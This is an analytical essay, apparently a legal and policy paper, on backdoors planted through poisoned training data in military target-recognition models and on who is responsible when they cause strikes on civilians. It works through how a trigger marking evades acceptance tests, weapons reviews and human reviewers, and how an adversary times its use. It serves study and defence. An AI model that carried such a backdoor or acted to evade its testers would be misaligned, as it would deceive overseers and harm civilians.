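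Before accepting a recogniser, a government can test it on labelled pictures not used in training. Suppose the vehicle recogniser classifies 3,000 such pictures without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

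That figure applies only to pictures like the ones in the test. If none of them showed a marked truck, the result would be the same however often the model got marked trucks wrong. Testing ten times as many clean pictures would lower the bound to 0.01 per cent, but the bound still wouldn't apply to marked trucks.

If one test picture in 10,000 shows a truck with the marking, a test of 3,000 pictures has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^3,000) of including at least one. The testers would then probably see a single error, perhaps on a muddy truck at an odd angle, and would have little reason to suspect sabotage. They would need about 63,000 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three marked trucks, which might begin to look like a pattern.

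Image recognisers in military use make far more mistakes than this, which makes a backdoor harder to detect. Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). At that rate, a test of 3,000 pictures would produce about 1,200 errors, and an extra one caused by a backdoor would go unnoticed.

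The test pictures may be poisoned too. If the vehicle recogniser's developer held back 3,000 of the 100,000 pictures at random for testing, about nine of the poisoned ones would be among them, each showing a marked truck labelled "armoured vehicle". The poisoned model would give that label, and the developer would count all nine answers as correct. On route (a), where the poison is in open data, a government can avoid this by testing with its own pictures. On route (b), the poison is in the government's own footage, and its test pictures may come from the same source. On route (c), the government approves the model before the poison arrives.

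A tester who knew which marking triggers the backdoor could expose it with a few pictures. But the adversary chooses the marking, and can pick one that rarely appears on vehicles until he needs it.

### Effects in the field

Ordinary errors are spread over a whole campaign, but an adversary can concentrate the errors from a backdoor by choosing when the trigger appears. The model can run for two years with no extra errors and then fail on every vehicle in one convoy.

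In the vehicle recogniser case, the backdoor makes the model identify civilian trucks as targets. The adversary has to get the marking onto the trucks or choose one that some of them already carry. A backdoor that makes the model ignore marked vehicles causes missed targets instead. It might be more useful to an army, which could paint the marking on its own tanks, and it would be harder for the other side to discover. A strike on civilians leaves evidence and often leads to an inquiry, but operators may never learn that their recogniser missed a tank.

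When units share a model, they share its faults. Armies often confirm a sighting by looking for a second one. If two recognisers each miss one tank in 20 for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same tank about once in 400. If they are copies of one poisoned model with a reliable backdoor, both will miss a marked tank every time, so checking with a second drone adds no protection. US combatant commands share Maven, though not necessarily the same image model. Versions that units have fine-tuned could also share the fault, since backdoors have survived fine-tuning in several experiments.

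The adversary can't use the backdoor indefinitely, because after strikes on several marked trucks, someone may notice what the trucks had in common. He would probably do best to save the trigger for an important operation.

Discovering a backdoor in one model can also take sound models out of use. A commander who does not know which other models were trained on the same data may withdraw them all. A false but believable claim of poisoning could have the same effect.

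Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He was speaking of deception in general, not of poisoned models. But he also said that to use AI in lethal operations, people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). An army that had found one backdoor could not regain that confidence by repeating its ordinary tests, because the poisoned model had passed them.

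### Two incidents involving bad data

In 2026, during the war with Iran, bad information passed through AI-supported work in two serious incidents. The published accounts do not attribute either incident to data poisoning.

On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story of the Chinese ship's near-boarding in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the mistake. That spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and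 found the error.

CNN's sources blamed the chatbot, and the accounts mention no adversary who planted or altered anything. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* mentions "poor or corrupted data" only as a long-standing general fear. However, CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

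As far as anyone has reported, this was an AI error and not data poisoning. But the report came in a format that the officers who received it were used to trusting, and they apparently did not realise at first that its central claim came from a chatbot. If the chatbot had taken the claim from a forged document, it would have looked the same to them.

The other incident, on 28 February, the first day of the war, was far worse. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In March, Livingstone gave a toll of at least 168.

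The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes how the entry became outdated. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, and separate entrances, by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 a US analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated that database.

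Preliminary findings in March pointed to old data. Livingstone reported that the military had based the target coordinates on outdated material from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that former officials blamed records kept by people. In September, a Bloomberg investigation summarised by The Straits Times reported Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The Pentagon has not published its report, and in October its officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. These findings therefore rest largely on what officials told journalists. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

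Minab was not a case of poisoning either. The false entry was left over from the site's military past, and nobody is reported to have planted it. Zee News finds no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system choosing the school by itself. Investigators could trace the error to 2019 because an analyst had written a note that contradicted the database, a kind of record that the weights of a poisoned model do not contain.

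Neither incident is a publicly confirmed poisoning of a fielded military system, and the experiments on poisoning and warnings from officials such as Swanson don't include one either. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A system with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, a missed target may leave no trace, and an armed force that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret.

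### How far a human reviewer would catch the error

Armed forces often cite human control as the safeguard against such errors. US Central Command says that people made the final decisions on what to strike in Iran. In the vehicle recogniser case, a reviewer has a real chance of preventing the strike, because trucks and armoured vehicles look different in a clear picture and the reviewer, unlike the recogniser, did not learn from the poisoned data. That chance is smaller if the picture is grainy or the screen shows only a label and a location.

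Human review offers much less protection against missed targets than against false alarms. Reviewers usually check only what the system has flagged, so they aren't shown a tank that the model failed to detect.

Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The participants were not approving strikes, so the finding may not carry over to trained operators working under military rules.

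Minab gives more direct evidence. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Those personnel were therefore relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job. The company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. They might have caught the old entry for the school. They would help less with the vehicle recogniser, because the model's own label is part of the intelligence being checked, which may therefore look consistent.

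Time also limits what reviewers can do. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, and planners had prepared some targets beforehand, so the figure is not the time anyone spent on each target. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and they also mentioned cuts to civilian protection staff.

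CNN's sources describe similar pressure in intelligence work. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, they say that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny and that the technology is pushing analysts to work faster. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

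People caught the mistake about the Chinese ship, though late. They were considering a single operation against a major power, and someone rechecked the evidence. A reviewer checking hundreds of vehicles would rarely have such a strong reason to stop. A backdoor makes this worse because the recogniser will have correctly identified the ordinary trucks the reviewer has already checked, and each correct answer makes the next one easier to approve.

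Even careful reviewers would let some errors through. If they caught nine out of ten mislabelled trucks, and each case were independent, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten marked trucks got past them. They would probably do better if they had to classify each vehicle from the picture before seeing the model's label. That takes longer, and the government customer decides how much time its reviewers get.

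## The case for holding the government customer and its commanders responsible

The government customer decides which recogniser to buy, which tests the model must pass, where its forces may use it, how long reviewers may look at a target and whether to fire. It can ask for provenance records before signing a contract and delay fielding the system if the supplier has none. It also gains the military advantage. No other party makes all of these decisions, and in the vehicle recogniser case the civilians die because of the decision to fire. On this view, the government should answer for the strike, whoever corrupted the data, because a state cannot outsource its legal duties to technology, as *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues.

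### Attribution to the state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible. They are not a treaty, but West (2024) notes in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that lawyers widely accept them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. Under Article 2, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ, including the armed forces, to the state. Under Article 7 this holds even when soldiers exceed their orders.

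Attribution is therefore easy in the vehicle recogniser case. Nobody has to show that the developer was acting for the state when it trained the model, because the state's own forces carried out the strike. The government may reply that the contractor's model was faulty, but that only explains why its forces fired on the truck, and the strike is still attributable to the state. West cites the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, who would also attribute the design and programming of an autonomous weapon to the state that deploys it. The argument here doesn't depend on that view, which seems too broad for a model that a private company sells to many customers.

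A contract cannot change any of this. The developer may promise to reimburse the government, which moves the cost. The duty not to attack civilians stays with the state, which owes it to other states that never signed the contract. (Whether the family could sue is a separate matter, since governments are often immune.)

A breach is harder to show because a mistaken strike does not always break the law of war. Much depends on what the attacking force did to avoid the mistake.

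### Precautions before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out those duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

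Article 57 requires a planner to do everything feasible to verify the target, so a planner can breach it even if nobody knows the training data was poisoned. The recogniser's label is one piece of evidence about the target. If a drone overhead could have supplied a clear picture of the truck within a minute, a planner who relied on the label alone did not do everything feasible.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, makes the stronger claim that an attacker who can't foresee how a system will perform breaks the rules by using it against people or objects, whether or not a civilian is hurt, because these duties assume such foresight. Taken strictly, this would exclude almost any neural network from targeting, poisoned or not, since nobody can foresee everything such a model will do. Human Rights Watch more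 or less accepts that result, since it wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI.

The briefing also argues that a force cannot create time pressure by choosing a fast AI system and then use lack of time as an excuse. This matters for campaigns such as the opening assault on Iran. But a commander could reply that speed was a military necessity, which the definition of "feasible" allows for. The briefing's argument is therefore strongest where speed was only a convenience.

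West proposes a standard that commanders could apply more easily. It would bar them from relying on an AI system that is worse than the available people at distinguishing military from civilian targets in the situation at hand. But commanders would base that comparison on test results, and the poisoned vehicle recogniser performs well in tests. West also notes that the law requires attackers to treat a person or object as civilian when in doubt, and that programmers can weight a system to do the same. This rule probably wouldn't stop a backdoor either, because the poisoned model is likely to label marked trucks with high confidence, so the operator would see no sign of doubt.

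Monitoring is more promising. West draws on what the law professor Peter Margulies calls "dynamic diligence", under which a unit using a learning weapon should watch how it behaves, test it regularly, review its performance after each action, be able to shut it down, and limit its use in time, area and scale. West adds that someone must make sure the data is current and uncorrupted. Reviews after an action are especially useful against a backdoor because they can find evidence, such as the wreck of a marked truck, that the acceptance test could not provide.

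The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty rule. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* nevertheless requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In the vehicle recogniser case, the false label is part of that information, so the presumption protects the people in the truck only if the commander requires more evidence than one label.

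### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of the Protocol applies long before any attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons.

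The vehicle recogniser would probably need a review even though it is not a weapon, because a "means" of warfare includes other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings as targets, meet this definition even though humans make the final decision. The recogniser does much the same job by showing operators where armoured vehicles appear to be.

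The buyer must do the review itself and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state. Britain, for example, reviews equipment even if a foreign army already uses it. If Britain bought a recognition system trained on Ukraine's battlefield frames, Ukraine's assurance would not be enough, even though British companies cannot take the frames away to examine them.

It is less clear that a review would find poisoned data. Reviewers are mainly lawyers, who depend on engineers and test results, and they assess a weapon's normal or expected use. Buchan does consider sabotage, including attackers who hack into a system during development so that it will attack civilians, and he expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive use, to stable surroundings or to constant human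 control, or reject it. Yet Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, reports that lawyers still disagree about whether a review of an autonomous weapon has to cover its software, its later versions or its training dataset, so on the narrowest view a state could complete a review without checking where the training data came from.

American reviews are also narrower in that the United States conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Assaad and Dorsey think it arguably is, in which case it would bind the United States. Buchan sees obstacles to that view because few states carry out reviews, and the United States and Israel, the main states outside the treaty that do, do not describe them as a customary obligation. He relies instead on Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified.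 It requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war, and he infers that they must check a new weapon against that law before fielding it.

US review policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems", not other means of warfare. A targeting sensor built into a missile would count as part of the weapon, but a recogniser that runs on a separate screen and serves many different weapons might not. Whether the vehicle recogniser is reviewed could therefore depend on how the integrator connected it.

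### Whether retraining calls for a new review

The review duty applies to "new" weapons, and a retrained model may not seem new because it keeps the same name, interface and purpose. Buchan would require another review only when a change is material, judged case by case. Under his test, a program that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into theirs, but an AI-enabled drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects the view, held by Australia and some scholars, that states must review AI systems continuously throughout their life cycle.

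Buchan does not explicitly discuss retraining. His test suggests that retraining the vehicle recogniser requires no new review, because the model's function is still to find vehicles. But if 300 of the new frames are poisoned, the model's treatment of marked trucks has changed completely, which is highly material to the people inside them. Nobody can know this when deciding whether to hold a review.

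Assaad and Dorsey reach the opposite conclusion about learning systems. They argue that one review before deployment is no longer enough because these models can change afterwards, so states may need continuous or repeated reviews. They also want a new review when a system's use changes, as it did when operators began using Maven, originally a tool for analysing video, to find targets. Buchan would probably agree about Maven, since a move into targeting is a material change, but disagrees with them about routine updates.

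Continuous review would be expensive. A model that an integrator retrains every week would need 52 reviews a year, and many states do not seem to complete even one. More frequent reviews would not expose a backdoor if each relied on the same kind of clean test pictures. Reviewers would also need to ask where the new data came from and who labelled it. The source of the data may therefore be a better trigger for review than the size of the change. Retraining on footage that an enemy could have influenced would call for a review even if the update looked minor, while retraining on pictures that the army took of its own vehicles at home usually would not.

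### How governments assign the duty internally

Defence ministries have their own rules about who must take care. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If machine learning changes how a system operates, it must be tested again. For weapons within its scope, the directive is therefore clearer on retraining than Article 36, although it requires a new test and not necessarily a new legal review.

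Britain puts more weight on named individuals. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles requires human responsibility for an AI system to be clear throughout its life. If a poisoned recogniser caused deaths, investigators would at least know which officer to question first. However, the officer's role is administrative and does not make the officer guilty of a crime or liable to the victims.

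NATO's principles of responsible use, which its members adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for "clear human responsibility" and for AI applications that people can understand and trace, but leave each member to decide what this means in practice. A US-led political declaration on military AI is more specific about data. States that endorse it accept that their defence personnel should be able to audit the data sources behind military AI. West counted 54 endorsing states in 2024. The declaration isn't legally binding, but a government that has endorsed it will find it harder to argue that the origin of the training data was only its contractor's concern.

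### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the Pentagon insisted that it alone should decide how to use a model within the law. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he declared its products a supply chain risk.

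Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a statute about adversaries who might compromise military systems, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or introduce unwanted functions (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The majority did not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge would have (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

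Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the California injunction blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its contracts.

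The Pentagon's demand matters more for responsibility than who wins. A customer that refuses to let a supplier rule out some lawful uses has claimed the final say over use, so it cannot easily blame the supplier for the decision to strike. The government also defended its power to exclude a supplier over how its model might behave, even if the supplier meant no harm. A law about sabotage and unwanted functions seems to cover a planted backdoor, so the government apparently has the legal means to keep out a model whose training data it distrusts.

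The dispute proves less about responsibility for hidden defects. A clause that permits all lawful uses does not settle who is responsible when a model fails during one of them. The government's evidence also included occasions when Claude refused requests, and the court found it relevant that Anthropic had trained the model. By the government's own account, the developer had shaped how the model behaved, and the customer could not simply order it to behave differently.

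### A commander who could not have known

Suppose the recogniser has passed its tests and legal review. A colonel sees the label "armoured vehicle", looks at a grainy picture that does not contradict it and approves the strike. The backdoor is in the model's weights, where nobody could see it. The main objection to holding the military responsible is that it is hard to name anything the colonel should have done differently.

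The law has long protected officers who act on an honest but mistaken view of the facts. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged him by the situation as it had appeared to him. West applies a similar standard to AI, asking whether the target was lawful on the information available to the commander at the time.

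The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. Yang explains that international courts have generally required the accused to know that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events, or at least to foresee the risk and accept it. A careless colonel who should have asked for a better picture, but honestly believed that a truck was a tank, meets neither standard. He might still face military discipline for negligence.

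Command responsibility has a lower threshold. Commanders are guilty if they knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. "Had reason to know" comes close to negligence. But the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An honest operator has not committed one, and the recogniser does not count as a subordinate.

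A commander's legal position changes as evidence about the model comes in. He may not know anything is wrong after one strike on a marked truck. He has reason to suspect the model if photographs from three strikes show burnt civilian vehicles that all carry the same marking, or if the developer warns him about a compromised dataset. If he then keeps relying on the model to choose which vehicles to strike, without a further check, a prosecutor could argue that he foresaw the risk and accepted it.

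The state's position is different because the articles on state responsibility set no general requirement of fault, so the standard depends on the obligation the state may have broken. If the ban on attacking civilians allows for honest and reasonable mistakes, the colonel's strike involved no breach to attribute to the state. An absolute ban would make the state responsible however careful everyone was. International lawyers have not settled which reading is correct. West judges commanders by what they knew but argues that states must accept responsibility when autonomous weapons err, because the risk of error comes with using them. That may be fair, but it comes close to holding states to a stricter rule than their officers, and West does not explain the basis for that rule.

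A state can also breach the duty to take precautions when no single officer is guilty, because the relevant knowledge may be spread across different offices. For instance, the officers who approved the Minab strike may never have seen the analyst's 2019 note, but the state had the information. Yang points out that a state can also be responsible simply for fielding a system without adequate testing or review.

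The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 did not involve AI, but it shows that a state's forces can break the law of armed conflict without anyone being held criminally responsible. The aircrew and the forces on the ground mistook the hospital, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and 42 people died. US Central Command's investigation concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the attack a war crime because they had not known that they were striking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges.

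The objection therefore largely succeeds for the commander but only partly for the state. It is strongest where the government asked where the data came from, tested with independent pictures, gave its reviewers time and monitored the results, yet poisoned data still got through. If the law excuses reasonable mistakes, such a government has done nothing unlawful. One can still argue that fairness requires it to compensate the family, because it chose to run the risk and gained from it, but that does not show that it broke the law.

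### The three routes

The strike is attributable to the state on all three routes, and the duty to verify the target is the same. The routes differ in how much the government could have done about the 300 images beforehand.

On route (a), where the images came from open data, the government may have failed by not requiring a provenance record or not testing the model with its own pictures, though such a test might still have missed the backdoor. It has a good defence against a charge of carelessness if it took both steps, but a poor one if it accepted the developer's accuracy figures without asking about the data, particularly if it had endorsed the declaration on auditable sources.

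The case against the government is strongest on route (b), where the poison was in footage that the government supplied. It controlled access to the footage and could examine it, which the developer perhaps could not. If it failed to check the footage, it can hardly claim that the contractor misled it. The commander who ordered the strike may still be innocent, since he probably had nothing to do with the footage. An official who knew that someone had tampered with it and released it anyway would be much easier to hold responsible. If the footage came from an ally, the government may have had less opportunity to check it, but it still chose to rely on it.

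On route (c), where the poison arrived with retraining, the government can truthfully say that the version it reviewed was clean. But it also decided whether the integrator could retrain without asking and how much testing had to follow. If the contract allowed updates to go straight into use, the government helped let the poison in. A commander is also most likely to have had some warning on this route. The frames came from operations, perhaps his own, and military analysts may have approved the labels. If he knew that the model had just changed and that its mistakes had begun soon afterwards, his claim of good faith would be weaker than on the other routes.

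## The case for holding the developer responsible

On route (a) in the vehicle recogniser case, a government that asked for provenance records and tested the model with its own pictures has a good defence, because the developer, not the government, chose and held the 300 poisoned images. The developer decided which websites to collect from, which pictures to discard and which labels to trust. It then delivered a set of weights, and the government could not work out from them which pictures had been used.

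The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. Here that party seems to be the developer. At ten seconds a picture, one person could check all 100,000 in about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. The poisoned pictures show trucks but are labelled "armoured vehicle", a mistake that an attentive reviewer can see without suspecting sabotage or noticing the marking.

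Correcting poisoned labels also weakens the effect of any that the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer corrects 270 of the 300 marked trucks to "truck" and leaves 30 labelled "armoured vehicle". If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the loss is lowest when the model gives a marked truck about a 10 per cent chance of being armoured, so the model will normally classify it as a truck. A customer testing the finished model would have to guess the marking to get the same protection.

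The developer also has to do this only once, however many armed forces buy the model. Its customers would each have to repeat the work, if they could see the data at all, and they may be losing the skills to do it. Toh argues that licensing the Maven Smart System from Palantir discourages the military from developing the technical knowledge it needs to understand and reduce the system's risks. Buying a ready-made model could have the same effect.

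The argument gets weaker as datasets grow. Checking the 400 million pictures in LAION-400M at the same speed would take about 1.1 million hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work. A developer training at that scale has to rely on automatic filters, which an adversary can study and evade. The developer is still better placed than its customers to keep poison out, but doing so takes much more work than it does with a small dataset.

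### What a careful developer would do

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, and is not binding. But a lawyer arguing that a developer had been careless could cite it as evidence of what six government agencies considered good practice.

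The agencies advise taking data from authoritative sources where possible, checking a dataset before training on it, and not assuming that large web collections are clean. Checking a sample from each source separately is much more effective than sampling the whole dataset at random, unless the adversary has spread the poison thinly over many sites. If a developer checks 20 pictures drawn at random from the vehicle recogniser's whole training set, there is a 94 per cent chance that none of them is poisoned. But if all 300 poisoned pictures came from one website that supplied 600 pictures, a check of 20 pictures from that site would find about ten false labels.

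The guidance also recommends a provenance record that people can add to but not secretly alter, with each change digitally signed by the person who made it. If the developer found one false label, it could look up every other label that the same account had changed. It could also identify which of its other models were trained on the same pictures, so that a commander might not have to withdraw every model.

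Selecting data carefully is of little use if an employee can change the files afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats. In a scenario they set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the login details of several engineers at an AI company and work out how its data filters operate. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned text that passes the filters. The text is planted outside the company but gets through because of the break-in, so a developer has to protect its filtering rules as well as its data.

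A developer should also test for backdoors before delivery and after each update. A clean result cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, so the developer should also tell the customer what it does not know. The CISA guidance suggests that model developers certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer that never checked could truthfully sign that. A more useful statement would give the share of pictures whose origin the developer cannot establish, the sources that nobody sampled and the kinds of backdoor it did not test for. The customer could then decide whether to pay for more checks, restrict the model's use or buy something else.

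Developers may not do all this without pressure. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outages directly cost AI companies revenue and damage their relations with customers, so companies already work hard to prevent them. But they do not expect market incentives alone to produce the research and engineering needed to protect models from tampering. A backdoor costs the developer nothing until someone finds it, and customers cannot easily see and reward careful screening.

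### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act

The US Congress tried to apply some of that pressure through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Two of its sections cover the security of military AI, but only section 1513 is aimed at contractors.

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires the policy to cover threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and supply chain attacks. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems so that they withstand "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Those phrases are broad enough to include data poisoning, but the section does not mention it by name. The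 Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, apparently by mistake, since the phrase appears in section 1513.

Section 1513 requires a framework of security standards and best practices for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) mentions data poisoning once, alongside counterfeit parts, as an example of a supply chain risk. The definition of the technology covered is more important, because it includes the "data used in the development of such system" along with the source code and the weights. The framework must therefore cover the training set.

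The section directly requires the Secretary to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's procurement rules, or take similar action. Contractors would then have to follow the framework to do business with the Pentagon. The rules would cover any entity that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon.

That wording may leave out the vehicle recogniser's developer. If it sold the model only to the integrator, it may have no agreement with the Pentagon, and the rules would apply to it only if they required the integrator to pass them on to its suppliers. Under the section, the Pentagon must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are of greatest interest to hackers. A small image model trained on 100,000 pictures is not one of these, though people can die when it fails. The developer's best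 argument for lighter treatment would rest on another clause, which requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the downsides of slowing AI development.

*Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, predicts that the two sections will help the Pentagon prepare for both outsiders and insiders who might poison training data. But section 1513's item on insider threats refers to the Pentagon's own workforce. The general requirements for contractors would have to cover a dishonest engineer at the developer, and their content depends on rules the Pentagon still has to write.

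The purpose of section 1513 is prevention, and it does not make a developer liable to the victims of a strike. A developer that broke the rules made under it would mainly be in breach of its contract with the government.

### After the deadlines

The policy under section 1512 was due on 16 June 2026, and a report to Congress on the Pentagon's AI security practices was due on 31 August. Section 1513 set no deadline for its framework. It only required the Pentagon to send Congress a status update by 16 June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Neither section requires the department to publish the update or the report, and as of mid-November it does not seem to have published a framework or contract clause under section 1513.

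One reason to expect a long wait is that Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government data. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to the defence act for 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in the autumn of 2025. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its second phase, due to start that November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August 2026 commentary in the Washington Examiner. The suspension does not repeal section 1513, but a developer that delivered a recogniser in the autumn of 2026 probably had no binding duty under that section to screen for poisoned data, unless its contract contained one.

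The defence act for 2027 could add a duty to report. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a House subcommittee's May 2026 proposal for a Pentagon-wide programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness that could compromise a system's integrity, a definition that fits a backdoor well. If a problem needed a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it continued using the system. Contractors and subcontractors at every level could report problems, and the Pentagon could not take adverse contract action against them solely for a good-faith report.

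This protection would correct a weakness in a promise limited to *known* compromised data, which gives a developer a reason not to search its old datasets. Under the House text, the developer could search, report what it found and keep its contract, although a victim or another customer might still use the report against it.

The same text would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. The policy would then cover target-recognition software that only suggests targets, which it may not cover now. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants a central repository for incident reports and would write testing requirements for military AI into law.

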